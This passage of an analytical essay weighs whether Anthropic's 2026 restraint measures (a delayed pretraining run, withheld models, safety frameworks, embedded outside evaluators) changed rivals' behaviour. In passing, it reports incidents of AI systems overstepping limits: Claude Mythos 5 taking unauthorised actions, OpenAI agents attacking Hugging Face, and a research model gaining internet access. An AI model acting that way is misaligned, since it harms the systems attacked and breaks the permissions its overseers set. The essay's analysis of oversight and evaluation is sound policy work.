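Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days. That estimate came from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works and whose estimate of catastrophe Gan used.

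The model assumes that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a different proposal, a common limit on pretraining, but their argument helps explain why the number is so small. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that a developer could use post-training alone (the later stages that adjust a pretrained model) to reach an AI that can do AI research as well as the best humans. If so, going without a new pretraining run would delay the developer very little.

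They also point out that researchers keep finding better methods during a pause, and a later run can use them all. Suppose a run starting in November would have taken 17 weeks to reach some level of ability, and a run starting six weeks later needs only 12 weeks because the methods have improved. The later run reaches that level 18 weeks after the original start date, so a six-week delay has cost one week. (These numbers are invented.)

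Lifland's figure is uncertain because it depends on the AI Futures Project's view of how AI progress works, and he thinks it is slightly too low. If new pretrained models matter more than the project believes, the delay could be weeks. The project also has a stake in showing that Anthropic's step was not enough, because it wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and it applies to Anthropic's losses as well as to the benefits. If the company can make up most of the lost time, it loses much less than six weeks of its lead.

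Two to three days is between 5 and 7 percent of six weeks, and Anthropic used 19.4 percent of the five leading laboratories' compute at the end of 2025. These figures don't show that Anthropic got about a third of the influence its compute should have given it, because they measure different things. The 5 to 7 percent is the delay in one outcome as a share of the delay in one stage of training, while the 19.4 percent is Anthropic's share of the laboratories' chips, whatever they use them for.

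The same model gives a very different result for another step that Anthropic took, although its share of compute is the same in both cases. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Lifland gives these median delays:

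| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the model, a 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new AI model and slows the research itself. The estimate for the six-week delay generously assumes that the delay covers every small improvement to an AI model. So the effect of Anthropic's restraint depends heavily on which activity it restrains, which a share of compute doesn't measure.

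### Could anyone outside check the delay?

Amodei's announcement did not establish that Anthropic had given anything up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its chips to post-training as part of a normal cycle. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin.

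The best evidence that something changed is in Anthropic's share-listing document, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for "more than a month" to protect its parameters better. The document also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

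Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike Anthropic's delay, both ideas would need other companies to join in.

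Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays the complaint that Google wasn't slowing down, and notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google must have begun training those models well before it could have known about Anthropic's delay. A response to the delay would show up in the date of Google's next pretraining run, and Google has no obligation to publish that date.

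### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal a pause in 2026. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

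About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

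The dates only weakly support the idea that one company paused because the other did. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents that it had reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, so it may have started before OpenAI said anything in public. OpenAI had its own reason to pause, since a swarm of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Each company had just seen its own models attack real systems, which would probably have been enough to make it pause even if the other hadn't.

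OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into that pause and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Anthropic had presumably planned the release beforehand and may not have known that OpenAI had paused. There is no sign that either company slowed down because the other had.

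### Holding back a finished model

Keeping a finished model from the public gives rivals a more obvious chance to release first. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush to build chatbots began. By holding Claude back, Anthropic may have delayed that rush by a few months, but it could not prevent OpenAI from starting it.

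Anthropic did much the same with Mythos, which it held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing later that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, rivals used the time to catch up, which is roughly what the race models predict when a leader pauses alone. But Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of the year, so an outsider looking only at revenue would have missed the apparent shrinking of its technical lead.

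Holding back a model can also slow developers who learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream, because they gain partly from distillation and partly from methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If all the American laboratories kept each new model private for an extra six months, the Chinese ones would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap between the two groups might hardly change.

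This is the best argument that restraint by frontier developers can slow others down without their agreement. The argument is much weaker when only one company holds back, because others can still learn from its competitors. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a Chinese laboratory could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's clearest claim to have set an example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a company safety framework published in September 2023 that linked safeguards to what a model could do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would need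 protections that ordinary users can't easily get around.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By December 2024, Karnofsky counted three relatively detailed frameworks, from these three companies, and sixteen companies that had said they would produce something similar. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

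Within eighteen months, then, something that one developer had done voluntarily was normal among large ones. How much of that was due to Anthropic is harder to say, because there were several other causes:

- METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic thanked it for its help. It had almost no compute and no product to sell.
- The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.
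- The sixteen companies made their promise at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, so their later frameworks fulfilled a promise to governments.
- Laws in the European Union, California and New York have since required some developers to publish comparable documents.

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence for imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul summit or any of those laws. But OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it was writing such a policy, and it was dealing with the same evaluators and British officials as Anthropic. Anthropic's example probably affected the timing and format of OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI would probably have had one by 2025 anyway.

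The example may have influenced other developers more through legislation than through imitation. Legislators can more easily require a safety framework when several large developers already have one, because those developers would struggle to argue that it is impossible. California's law applies even to developers that would not have copied a competitor voluntarily.

A company can also copy the document without adopting the practice it describes. thezvi worries that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy a reporting requirement without changing much internally.

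### Promises that gave way

The most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Other developers copied the framework but did not promise unconditionally to stop. In early 2026 Anthropic weakened its own pledge, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's year. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained to Time that it made little sense to be bound by unilateral commitments if competitors were blazing ahead.

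OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This gives the least careful frontier developer some influence over OpenAI's safeguards, regardless of that developer's share of compute or revenue. It is a small version of Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem, except that the least careful developer can also lead a more careful one to weaken its own safeguards.

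In delaying in late 2026, Anthropic therefore did part of what it had stopped promising to do. Tech Trenches notes that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough for it to resume.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

The clearest case of influence by example followed the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. These are people from an outside group, such as METR, who have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal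 risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions.

Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI within hours of Amodei's, as Alberto also describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The practice was specific and unusual, and no law required it. This is much better evidence of one developer influencing another than the slow spread of safety frameworks is.

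But OpenAI was also under other pressure. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response, which accepted that the world might at some point need to slow AI progress. In August, METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The attack, carried out by OpenAI's own agents, gave the company good reason to give outsiders access.

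Amodei's example could have had a great deal of influence on when OpenAI promised embedded evaluators and much less on whether it ever did. Some invented probabilities illustrate this, with M as the change his example made to the probability of each outcome. OpenAI made the promise in September. Suppose the chance of that was 5 percent without his essay and nearly 100 percent with it. M for the date is then about 0.95. If there was a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would have made the promise by mid-2027 without the essay, M for whether it ever made one is only about 0.4.

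Neither figure measures how much the evaluators can see. In *AI #197*, thezvi writes that OpenAI allows "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, he argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is providing the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient. The access is also voluntary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then narrow the access when an audit would delay training.

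Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI don't appear to have made the same commitment, although Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slower pace on the same day as Altman. The White House accord calls for its signatories to have an external auditor, which is a looser requirement. So the example led one company, Anthropic's closest competitor, to match it quickly and publicly. It seems to have had the opposite effect in China, where the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

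### Evidence that would separate influence from coincidence

Dated internal records would help most. If an August draft shows that OpenAI was already planning to host evaluators, Amodei's essay at most brought the announcement forward. If nobody at OpenAI had suggested hosting them before 12 September, the case for imitation becomes strong. Embedded evaluators are well placed to collect such records, if companies let them publish the dates. They could also record the planned start date of each large training run in advance, so that a later claim of a six-week delay could be checked against it.

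Comparing developers would be harder because they all read Amodei's essays, but they don't all compete with Anthropic for the same staff. If his account of hiring is right, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should adopt its practices sooner than those that lose few, even when they face the same laws and have had similar incidents. With only four or five American rivals, one practice could easily fit this pattern by chance. A dozen practices would be more convincing, as long as the researcher started from a list of every practice Anthropic had announced, because counting only those that others later adopted would make almost any company look influential.
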